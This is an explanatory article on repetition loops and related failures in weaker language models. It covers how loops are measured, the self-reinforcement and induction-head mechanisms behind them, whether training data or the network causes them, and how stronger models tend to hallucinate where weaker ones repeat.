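# Repetition loops and other failures of weaker language models: causes, detection and repair

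## What repetitive degeneration is and how it is measured

Repetitive degeneration is a failure of language models in which the output collapses into repeated or nearly repeated text, often until the software running the model cuts it off. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, to list the 88 official constellations in alphabetical order. The first 47 entries were mostly correct and ended with Virgo, but the remaining 41 were all Volans. Virgo is 86th in the alphabetical list, so the model had already skipped about forty constellations and had nearly reached the end of the alphabet with 41 entries still to fill. With the model's reasoning mode off, seven of eight runs of this prompt failed in a similar way.

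The modern study of the problem starts with *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), in which Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed that the decoding methods then in common use, which favour the most probable text, tend to produce bland and repetitive writing. Instruction-tuned models later made the problem seem partly solved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Small reasoning models are more prone to it, according to *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* by Liquid AI, a company that builds such models. Whether only weak models loop depends on what counts as a loop and what counts as weak.

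### How a model picks the next token

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that nothing in this procedure checks whether a paragraph repeats the one before it.

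Suppose that only four names have a real chance of following "48." and that each name is a single token. The middle column below gives the model's own probabilities, and the other two show how a setting called temperature changes them.

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volans | 68% | 50% | 38% |
| Vulpecula | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| Vela | 6% | 15% | 21% |
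| Lyra | 1% | 5% | 12% |

Greedy decoding always takes the top row. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, which favours the front-runner, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Top-p sampling trims the unlikely end of the list: it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws only from those. With p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, Lyra drops out. At a temperature of 0.5 Vela goes too, because Volans and Vulpecula already cover 93%. (A related setting, top-k, simply keeps the k most probable tokens.)

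Language models tend to repeat themselves more at lower temperatures. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, counted stretches of six tokens in which the model gave every token a probability of at least 0.9. For one topic, the count for Pythia, an older open model, rose from 1,337 at a temperature of 0.7 to 8,787 at 0.2, and the text became more repetitive. But random sampling only helps while other tokens still have a realistic chance of being chosen. A span becomes more probable as copies of it accumulate in the context, and in one loop that Lazaridis and colleagues examined, the model gave the first token of the next constellation name a probability of 0.99997.

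A model normally ends its answer by emitting a special end token. A looping model usually doesn't emit one, so it continues until it reaches the length limit, a cap on new tokens that the operator chooses. The cap was 1,536 tokens in the main Gemma experiments and about 30,000 in some work on reasoning models.

### Kinds of loop

In a repetition loop, the model repeats the same span word for word. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) describes a typical case in which a model compressed with a method called TEAL began coherently, then repeated the fragment "Wait, no, I." for tens of thousands of characters. In another run, the compressed model reached the correct value but started looping before it stated that value as its answer, and the grader marked it wrong. Models can also repeat numbers, and *Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds that loops of numbers and loops of statements have different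 triggers.

The Volans list is instead a list collapse, in which the numbering continues while the entries converge on one answer. Because the number changes on every line, no long span of text repeats exactly, although any reader can see that the list has broken down.

Self-correction loops, in which the model keeps rephrasing one uncertain point and expressing doubt about it, are harder to detect. The wording varies, so a search for repeated text may find nothing. When trying to list the episodes of *The Wire*, Gemma 4 31B could generate thousands of tokens about a single title, write that it was looping, and start over. Lazaridis and colleagues gave the 26B Gemma model a longer limit (4,000 or 8,000 tokens) on three difficult list prompts. Of 48 runs, 17 ended in word-for-word loops, another 17 hit the limit with the model still correcting itself, and only 14 finished.

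Two papers that report on "doom loops" can be counting different failures. Liquid AI uses "doom loop" for word-for-word repetition until the context runs out, while Lazaridis and colleagues use "doom looping" for the cycle of self-correction. Both failures can also occur in one run, since a model may doubt itself for pages and then get stuck repeating one phrase. By convention, *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a run that meets the criteria for both as looping.

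Good text often repeats itself. Songs have refrains, tables have recurring entries, and a long program may call the same function dozens of times. Gemma 4 31B sometimes checked its constellation list with a line of the form "W: (none), X: (none), Y: (none), Z: (none)" before writing out all 88 lines and stopping, and the detector wrongly flagged these runs as loops. Unlike a real loop, this kind of repetition serves a purpose and then ends. The definition in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* excludes a repeated equation or a deliberate restatement if the model goes on to finish normally.

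### Three detection rules

A loop rate is the share of generations that a stated rule classifies as looping, so how meaningful it is depends on how well the rule identifies loops. Three rules matter most for the evidence on loops.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if any 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive units of text, such as tokens) appears in it at least 20 times. Liquid AI looks for a section that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters. Lazaridis and colleagues look only at the end of the output, for an exact pattern of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row. They also flag list collapse when four consecutive lines are identical apart from list markers, capitalization and spacing.

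Including punctuation, the sentence "Wait, let me check whether the sum of the odd digits is really 18." has 66 characters and about 16 tokens. The table applies the rules as originally worded and counts every copy of the sentence, including the first.

| Output | 30-gram, 20 times | Four repeats, 60 characters | 5–40 tokens, three times at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence 3 times, at the end | no | no | yes |
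| The sentence 10 times, at the end | no | yes | yes |
| The sentence 25 times, at the end | yes | yes | yes |
| The sentence 25 times, then a normal answer | yes | yes | no |
| A 100-token block of several different lines, 6 times, at the end | no | yes | no |
| The Volans list | no | no | no, but the list rule flags it |

The 30-gram rule triggers only at 21 copies of this sentence, because 30 tokens span almost two copies. The rules' results differ just as much on real outputs. Lazaridis and colleagues ran their own detector and Liquid AI's on the same 400 outputs of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Their detector flagged 74 outputs as loops (18.5%) and Liquid AI's flagged 181 (45%), with 71 flagged by both. Most of the difference came from repeating blocks longer than the 40-token ceiling, with a median length of 322 characters.

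Lazaridis and colleagues compared detectors with human judgment on 81 Gemma outputs, which reviewers read without seeing any detector's results. The initial judgments agreed on 69 outputs and a third judgment settled the other 12, leaving 44 repetitive outputs and 37 that were not. Using both of its rules, their detector flagged 41 outputs, of which 36 were repetitive, for a precision of 0.878. It therefore found 36 of the 44 repetitive outputs, a recall of 0.818. Liquid AI's rule wrongly flagged only one output, for a precision of 0.963, but it missed 18 of the 44 repetitive ones, for a recall of 0.591.

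Four of the first detector's five false alarms came from checking lines like the "(none)" example, which look identical because the clean-up step reduces them to nothing. Its eight misses were all long blocks or blocks that varied between copies. Of Liquid AI's 18 misses, 12 were list collapses, but every prompt in the audit asked for a list, which favors a detector with a list rule. The Qwen outputs, on which Liquid AI's rule flags far more, have no human labels. The audit is a reason to take a flag from either detector seriously, but it does not show which one is better on reasoning text.

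Thresholds matter as much as the choice of rule, and they can distort the comparison between weak and strong models. Using greedy decoding on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, Pipis and colleagues found loops in 30% of responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B and 4% from QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. When they loosened the rule to a 10-gram that appears 10 times, the figures rose to 84% and 49%, and the ratio between them fell from more than seven to less than two. They read the extra hits and judged nearly all of them harmless, such as an algebraic expression that the solution needed repeatedly. Small changes around the strict setting did not change the order of the models.

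Studies of compressed models use still other rules. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* counts an output as degenerate if at least 80% of its four-word sequences are repeats. *ShortOPD* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) searches the last 512 tokens for a short cycle and allows mismatches in up to a tenth of the positions. Because the rules differ, percentages from different papers are rarely comparable, and it is much safer to interpret differences within one paper under one rule.

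### What "weaker" can mean

A model may be weaker because it has fewer parameters, the numbers that training sets. It may also have been trained on fewer tokens in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, or have had less post-training, the later stage that teaches it to follow instructions or to reason at length. Compressing a finished model can also weaken it. Pruning does this by removing layers or other parts, and quantisation by storing each parameter in fewer bits.

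Larger models and models with more training do not always loop less. On AIME, Pipis and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model looped in 76% of greedy responses and a related 32-billion-parameter model in 37%, so size seems to help. Post-training can increase looping. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which has had additional training to reason, looped in 43% of responses, while the ordinary instruction-tuned Phi-4 barely looped, even though the study used a looser threshold for instruction-tuned models to allow for their shorter answers. Size does not always help, either. In the Gemma study, the 31B model, the largest of the four, looped in 13 of 64 runs with reasoning on, compared with 6 of 64 for the much smaller E2B.

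Quantisation can cause loops even though it leaves the number of parameters unchanged. In *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B made no repetitive errors at full precision on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. After the model was compressed to 2 bits per parameter and retrained with each of three existing methods, it made such errors on 11.4% to 54.0% of the questions. Because the same model did not loop before compression, these results are weak evidence that small size alone causes looping.

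Pruning does similar damage. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that the share of repetitive outputs from a Llama model rose from 12.4% to 63.1% after one kind of pruning and from 15.4% to 63.7% after another, even with further training afterwards. But repetition is a poor measure of how much ability a model has lost. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing layers from several models sharply reduced their mathematics and coding performance, in some cases while the text remained largely fluent. When layer 24 was removed from a Mistral model, repetition rose sharply but scores stayed about the same, because the model rambled on after giving valid answers.

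Heavier damage can make loops disappear. When Zhang and colleagues removed a quarter of the parameters of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 84% of its outputs on 192 prompts ended in repetition. When they removed more layers, the text became incoherent instead of looping. A low loop rate can therefore mean either that a model is sound or that it is so damaged that its output is incoherent.

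## Why repetition makes more repetition likely

A repetition loop persists because each copy of a span makes another copy more likely. In an example from *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a model using greedy decoding continued a passage about a lunar crater. After one ordinary sentence, it wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands." When the next sentence also opened with "The South", the context already contained a precedent for how to continue, and the model wrote the same sentence again. Each copy added another precedent, and the model never left the loop. According to an appendix to the paper, the probability of the word "located" rose with almost every copy, an effect called self-reinforcement.

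### How much each copy adds

Xu and colleagues trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia text with over 100 million words. Loops that a model writes itself are hard to measure, because the model does not always fall into one and stray tokens break up the copies. The researchers therefore made the loops themselves by repeating a sentence up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability the model gave each token in each copy. For the sentence "I love oranges." they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

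A single earlier occurrence was enough to raise the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, in all three sets. With further copies the average probability kept rising and then levelled off at a ceiling. So did the share of tokens that had become the model's top choice, which is what counts for greedy decoding. (With random sampling, small gains per token add up over a sentence. If each of 14 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence recurs 23% of the time, and at 0.99 it recurs 87% of the time.)

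When repeated, sentences that were more probable to begin with rose in probability faster and levelled off at a higher value. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, which makes it prone to repetition loops.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the same effect in much larger models from the OPT family (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and the LLaMA family (7 to 65 billion). In the smallest LLaMA, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Even for strings of random tokens, the probability rose from near zero to almost 1. Xu and colleagues had seen a weaker effect on random strings, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the size of the models and their training sets may explain the difference. In a more recent test described in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, the probabilities also saturated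 quickly when a sentence about a cemetery was repeated.

Inexact copies can also make repetition more likely. Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of each repeated sentence fixed and replaced the rest with fresh random tokens. Within several repetitions, the probability of the later fixed token rose from about 0 to 0.4 when the two were adjacent. It rose to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them, and the distance made little difference. This fits the Volans list, in which only the line number changed.

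Larger models showed stronger reinforcement, especially between non-adjacent tokens, so models do not outgrow it. Self-reinforcement can be useful. If a prompt contains several solved multiple-choice questions, the repeated "Answer:" and the letters after it help keep the model's reply to A, B, C or D. But it can also mislead the model. After a series of examples in which "True" followed "Answer:", LLaMA-65B answered "True" when asked whether a report of falling revenue was positive.

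### Induction heads

Xu and colleagues measured the effect but left its deeper causes to future work. One possible cause is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Most current language models are transformers, which move information between tokens through components called attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to the earlier positions and brings in information from those with the highest weights. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

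An induction head depends on another head to do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the process with the sequence ABCAB. A head in an earlier layer adds some information to each position about the token just before it, so the position of C carries information about B. At the final B, the induction head matches the current token against this information, attends to C and makes C more probable as the next token. Once the model has written C, the process can repeat. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads promote "sat on the mat".

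The rule works for any tokens, which would explain why random strings also reinforce themselves. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Extra copies would also make repetition more likely, since each one adds another match with the same continuation.

Olsson and colleagues found strong causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text better, in small models made only of attention layers. Disabling the heads removed much of that ability. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational, since the heads form during the same short phase of training in which in-context learning improves sharply. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, later intervened on induction heads in Llama-3-8B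 and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2. Blocking the induction pattern in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads. This is strong evidence that larger models use these heads to match patterns, but it is not yet evidence about repetition loops.

### Models that cannot stop repeating a word

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, asked models to repeat a token a set number of times, from 2 to 512. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 billion and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Every model produced too many copies. The excess grew dramatically as the requested number rose, and became very large past some point. Common words and numbers set off runaway repetition most easily, while with rare tokens the models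 often stopped too soon.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models were not simply miscounting, because a model that counts poorly should fall short about as often as it overshoots. This argument is not conclusive, since a model that loses count and copies by default would also overshoot. The failure appeared at every size they tested, from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, but this is little evidence about the largest models.

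Researchers tested whether induction heads were responsible for repetition by running Qwen2.5-7B on random sequences that contained a pattern to copy, and then on versions with the pattern broken. They transplanted the activity of one head at a time from the intact run into the broken one and measured how much of the correct prediction returned. They classed the 2% of heads that restored the most as induction heads. These heads' share of all heads' influence rose sharply during runaway repetition but stayed fairly low on ordinary benchmark questions.

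Wang and colleagues then weakened the induction heads progressively as the output grew longer. They write that the model could then follow requests for up to 512 repetitions accurately, but their table gives a count of only 118.9 for a request of 512. If the table is right, the model stopped far too early instead of repeating forever. Halving the heads' output throughout did not stop the runaway repetition. The experiment is decent evidence that induction heads help sustain this kind of repetition, but much weaker evidence that weakening them makes the model stop at the requested count.

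Another problem is that the prompt asked for repetition, and the researchers supplied the first eight copies when the requested count was above eight. A model that starts looping in the middle of an ordinary text has been given neither the instruction nor the copies.

### Two routes to the same loop

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared the two situations in Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They took the first 50 characters of sentences from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and let the models continue greedily. The smallest model fell into repetition on 98.9% of the prompts, the middle one on 82.5% and the largest on 83.1%. The prompts that led to repetition formed the "natural" condition. For the "copying" condition, the researchers presented each repeated passage twice, with no other text. Both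 prompts led to the same output, so any differences had to be inside the model.

The first difference between the conditions was in confidence. The 1.4-billion-parameter model assigned the repeated tokens high probabilities from the start in the natural condition, but in the copying condition the probabilities began low and jumped after the second copy. Part of this gap comes from the design, because the natural prompts were selected for having a greedy continuation that repeats, and the first copy in the copying condition was not selected that way.

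The comparison of attention heads is harder to dismiss. For each head, Mahaut and Franzon estimated how much it favoured the token that continues the cycle over the most likely token that would break it. In the copying condition, most heads had little effect, a few strongly favoured repetition, and others increasingly opposed it. In the natural condition, many heads each contributed somewhat to the repetition and none strongly opposed it. One head in layer 8 favoured repetition in the natural condition and opposed it in the copying condition.

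Two attention heads were active in both conditions. In the natural condition, their activity peaked abruptly at the second cycle, when the context first contained two identical passages. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop may start for other reasons and then, after a few copies, activate the copying mechanism as well. If so, induction heads would do more to keep such a loop going than to start it.

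The last test replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling. When the prompt contained several copies, models in the copying condition tended to reproduce the same loop even at high values of p. In the natural condition, what they repeated varied more. For example, one natural prompt, an advertisement for a film download, led to a loop about a different film under greedy decoding. At p = 0.2 the model looped on the advertised film, and at 0.6 it wrote an ordinary sentence about superhero films. The matching prompt in the copying condition produced the greedy loop at every setting. How a loop began therefore partly determines when sampling can no longer escape it.

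In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two conditions looked much more alike and the same two heads dominated both, so it may have had only one way to repeat itself. The 6.9-billion-parameter model broadly resembled the middle one, but the researchers had to run it at reduced numerical precision, which makes its internal measurements less reliable. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar division between natural repetition, which emerges very early in training, with attention collapsing onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks, and prompted copying, which relies on a specialised circuit that develops later.

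### Does the cause lie in the data or the network?

Neither mechanism explains why training produces models that repeat themselves. One group of researchers looks for the cause in the training text, and another looks for it in the trained network.

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, put the blame on language itself. They start from a simplified generator that remembers only one word, known as a Markov model. Let $B_{ij}$ be the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$. The probability of being back at word $i$ after $k$ steps is then entry $(i,i)$ of the matrix $B^k$. They define the average repetition probability as

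$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

where $n$ is the number of words in the vocabulary and $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the entries for returning to the starting word, and the exponent is $2k$ because a repetition means going round a loop of $k$ steps twice.

With greedy decoding, every word has exactly one successor, so $\zeta n = 1$ and $R$ can become infinite. Suppose "I" leads to "like", "like" to "it", "it" to "but", and "but" back to "I". Once the generator writes "I", it will repeat "I like it but" forever. The risk is greatest with what Fu and colleagues call high-inflow words, which are very likely to follow many other words. Text keeps returning to these words, and each return can repeat the loop.

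But self-reinforcement can't happen in a model that uses only the previous word, because "oranges" is exactly as probable after "love" on the hundredth copy as on the first. Xu and colleagues object that real models clearly use more of the context. Fu and colleagues extend their result to more realistic models, but only if the probabilities at each step stay close to those of the simple model. In a loop, those probabilities move further from the simple model's with every copy.

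In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) also trace the problem to the training data, but to ordinary repetition within texts. They sorted the documents in each of five datasets by how repetitive they were, divided each dataset into six parts with the same number of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

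This correlation could have other causes, so they also changed the training. In "repetition dropout", they randomly hid repeated word sequences from the model's attention, which forced it to predict text without relying on them. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows the share of two-word sequences in the greedy output that were repeats.

| | Wikitext-103 | FreeLaw (legal texts) | OpenWebText2 (web pages) |
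|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% |
| Repeated sequences hidden | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Human text | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The control makes this the best causal evidence in the dispute. However, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 22.0 to 28.3 on Wikitext-103, compared with 23.5 for the control. Models learn something useful from repetition in the training data.

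Li and colleagues investigated why models learn to repeat themselves. Only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 occur twice in a row, so a model can hardly learn to loop by imitation. But the articles often repeat the names and terms of their subject. When the researchers hid earlier occurrences of these words from a trained GPT-2, it became noticeably worse at predicting later ones. Hiding earlier occurrences of grammatical words made little difference. On this account, a model learns to copy because copying helps it predict the words a text is about, and loops are a by-product. Similarly, Yan and colleagues found in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia that the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again.

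Li and colleagues also reinterpreted the high-inflow theory. Fu and colleagues had reduced repetition by merging high-inflow pairs of words into single units. Li and colleagues found that merging only the pairs that were also repetitive worked about as well, although it affected 8.1% of the training words instead of 31.1%. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs did not help.

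The dropout experiment does not rule out the network explanation. The researchers left the words of the training text in place and changed what the model could learn from them. A copying circuit does little to improve predictions when the model has no access to earlier copies, so a supporter of the network explanation would expect the same result. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, connect the two explanations. They measure how often a token recurs within a context and how reliably the same token follows it again. If four tokens recur and only two of them have the same successor as before, the reliability is one half. How often word pairs repeat in the training data affects whether induction heads form. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) uses training data in which copying cannot predict the next token, to suppress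 copying and, with it, repetition.

### What a comparison of finished models can decide

If training data alone determined how models repeat themselves, models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested a version of this idea on 17 existing models. Each run starts from two random tokens. The model adds its most probable next token, the older of the two drops out, and the process repeats with the new pair. Some runs end in a single token that predicts itself forever, such as one line break after another. The census counts how many of 96 runs end this way.

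Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers from the same laboratory, trained on the Pile.

| Model | Runs ending in a token that repeats forever | Runs reaching the most common endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 80% | 79% |
| Pythia 160M | 43% | 43% |
| Pythia 410M | 46% | 45% |
| Pythia 1B | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0% | 54% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 4% | 59% |

The line break is the most common endpoint for six of these seven models. Both families often reach it, but only the Pythia models stay there. The comparison between Pythia 160M and GPT-Neo 125M was decisive because Vera Zúñiga had committed in advance to withdrawing the claim if two models so close in size fell into the same class.

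So the corpus and the number of parameters do not together determine the result on this measure. The families also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and other choices, so we cannot tell from the census what does. The census also does not refute Li and colleagues, because they changed the training and observed the effect, while comparing finished models only shows that they differ. The closest thing to an experiment here is a Pythia model trained on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. It scored much the same (43% against 46%), but the result is unclear because the smaller corpus meant that the model went through much of the text a second time.

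The census is evidence against the high-inflow theory. In 12 of 13 models the favourite endpoint had a high inflow, but so do common words. Compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the endpoint had an unusually high inflow in only one model. This agrees with Li and colleagues, who themselves downgraded the theory.

The two-token window is a more basic limit. Copies cannot accumulate in so short a context, so self-reinforcement as Xu and colleagues measured it cannot occur. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, the self-repeating endpoints vanished in four of six models. Adding a nine-token prompt could also change the result drastically. The census does not measure how often GPT-Neo loops in real text compared with Pythia.

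### Why some models loop more often

Self-reinforcement explains well why loops persist, but not how often they start in models of different sizes. Yan and colleagues found stronger reinforcement in larger models, including larger OPT models, so if reinforcement alone set the loop rate, larger models should loop more. But when Li and colleagues measured repetition in greedy output from the OPT family, it fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters. Beyond that size the gains shrank, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

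Training seems to matter as well. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with little repetition, and the share of repeated two-word sequences in its output fell from 47.8% to 15.1%. After fine-tuning on a more repetitive set built from Wikipedia text, the share was 54.1%. The two sets differ in more than repetition, so this is suggestive at best. Model families also vary widely. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) studied output without the usual chat formatting and found degenerate text in 1.9% of generations from DeepSeek models and 10.3% from Qwen models.

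The events just before the first repetition may matter more than those after it. Gemma, for instance, began to repeat Volans only when it had nearly reached the end of the alphabet.

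## How failures under uncertainty change as models get stronger

Near the end of the alphabet, Gemma had 41 lines left to fill and almost no constellations to put in them. A model in that position can repeat an earlier answer, invent a new one or stop. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) call repetition and invention fallback behaviours, which a model produces when it lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. They found that weaker models mostly repeat themselves, while stronger ones increasingly produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They also describe an intermediate behaviour, a milder degeneration in which a model rephrases what it has already written or reuses a pattern with small changes.

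### Asking for 25 answers when only five exist

The researchers created uncertainty by asking for more answers than exist. One prompt reads "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by "1." on a new line, so the obvious continuation is a numbered list. The rings have five colours, which leaves at least 20 lines with no new correct answer. The researchers selected the main set of 95 such questions from nearly 300 candidates. No question has more than 15 correct answers, and the answers are short, well known and usually go by a single name.

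A program splits the output into entries and compares each one with the list of correct answers, allowing for small differences in wording. It labels a new entry correct if it matches and a hallucination if it doesn't. Any entry the model has already given counts as repeated, even if it was wrong the first time. The program also records whether the model ended its output, changed the subject or lapsed into text that no longer followed the format. When the researchers checked samples by hand, the program was right more than 95% of the time. Most of the experiments used greedy decoding.

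The table shows how three models might respond to "The following 25 planets are in our solar system". The middle row is a real output from the study, and the other two are invented for comparison.

| Model | Its 25 entries | Correct | Hallucinated | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (invented) | Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, then Mars on the other 21 lines | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Real output | The eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, then the last four of these over and over | 8 | 5 | 12 |
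| Strong (invented) | The eight planets, then Pluto, ten other small bodies and three moons, then three repeats | 8 | 14 | 3 |

None of the three stops after Neptune. The real output went on past line 25, where the model copied the prompt and started the same list again. But its wrong answers had all once been considered planets, Pluto officially until 2006 and the other four by astronomers in the early nineteenth century. Giving such an answer takes some knowledge, whereas repetition only requires copying from the context. This is why Ivgi and colleagues call repetition the simplest fallback and hallucination the most complex.

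### Size, pretraining and instruction tuning

The best-controlled test of model size uses the Pythia family, whose eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained in the same way on the same data. Larger models gave more correct answers, more hallucinations and fewer repeats, and they broke the list format less often. The OLMo and Llama 2 families showed the same trend, although Ivgi and colleagues excluded the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model because its output was so poor that they suspected a fault in the published weights.

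Asking for 25 answers might itself force the model to fail, so the researchers also tested a prompt without the number, "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:". From the smaller to the larger Pythia models, repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list, and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Hallucinations rose by about half as much as repeats fell, so stronger models did not simply swap one failure for the other. Even the larger models repeated themselves more often than they hallucinated.

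Another set of prompts asked about people and works that do not exist, such as 25 manga by the fictitious artist Haru Tanemura. No answer can be correct, so the best response is to say so or change the subject. The Pythia models never did either. Hallucinations made up about 15% of answers from models with fewer than one billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones, while the share of repeats was lower in the larger models.

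Training a model for longer has a similar effect to making it larger. After 2 to 4 billion tokens of pretraining, roughly the first 1% of its full run of nearly 300 billion, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mainly repeated itself. As training continued, it repeated itself less and produced more correct answers and more hallucinations. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia and two OLMo models changed in the same way.

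*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, may help explain why this happens. Early in pretraining, a model's predictions mostly track how common each word is. Later they track common pairs of words, and then sequences of up to five. Every model they tested went through these phases in the same order, and scores on standard tests mostly rose after the last phase. A model at an early checkpoint may therefore have little to draw on except common words and its own context. But Michaelov and colleagues did not measure repetition, so this link is a guess.

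Instruction tuning also reduced repeats and increased hallucinations. The effect was small in Dolly, a lightly tuned version of Pythia, and much larger in OLMo and Llama 2. Repeats may have dropped partly because instruction-tuned models emit an end token more often, and shorter lists leave less room for repetition.

### Can a model learn to stop?

Ivgi and colleagues also gave the base models (those without instruction tuning) examples of stopping at the end of a list. They put three short, complete lists before each question, such as the two moons of Mars, each followed by a new topic. Pythia and OLMo models changed topic only slightly more often than without the examples, and still produced over seven hallucinations per list on average.

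The Llama models were the exception, especially Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters). These models often changed the subject, leaving as many as 20 of the 25 lines unfilled on average. So a strong model can abstain if the prompt shows it how, although the share of hallucinations still rose with model size in these families.

The 410-million-parameter Pythia also seemed remarkably good at changing topic because the researchers' program miscounted its loops as abstention. When they read its outputs, they found that it usually listed about five facts, some of them repeats, and then wrote the same short list again and again.

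Instructions worked less well than examples. When the researchers asked the instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more, nearly all of the models hallucinated more than they had without the request.

### Do stronger models hallucinate more overall?

By contrast, *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) reports that larger models and models trained for longer hallucinated less. The researchers trained models of increasing size on a fixed collection of facts and counted only errors on questions whose answers appeared word for word in the training data.

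OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows a similar pattern in a newer model family. On FActScore, a test that breaks long answers into individual facts and checks them, the hallucination rate is 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 7.8% for the much smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano. On another test, about general concepts, the two models hardly differ (1.1% and 0.9%).

These results are compatible with those of Ivgi and colleagues, because they measure different things. If we set aside hallucinations that have other causes, then

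$$P(\text{hallucination}) = P(\text{gap}) \times P(\text{hallucination} \mid \text{gap})$$

where a gap means that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Suppose a weak model has a gap on half of all questions and hallucinates in 15% of those cases. Its overall rate is 7.5%. A strong model with gaps on only a tenth of questions could hallucinate in 60% of them and still have a lower rate, 6%. Asking for 25 answers guarantees a gap, so the list experiments mostly measure the second factor. The knowledge-graph experiment and OpenAI's chart reflect both.

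In the biographies that Ivgi and colleagues collected, larger Pythia models stated more facts about very obscure people, and a larger share of those facts were false. Sewon Min and colleagues, who created FActScore, had found that larger models within a family were generally more accurate. The disagreement remains unresolved, and the fact-checking relied on ChatGPT 3.5, which sometimes mislabels facts.

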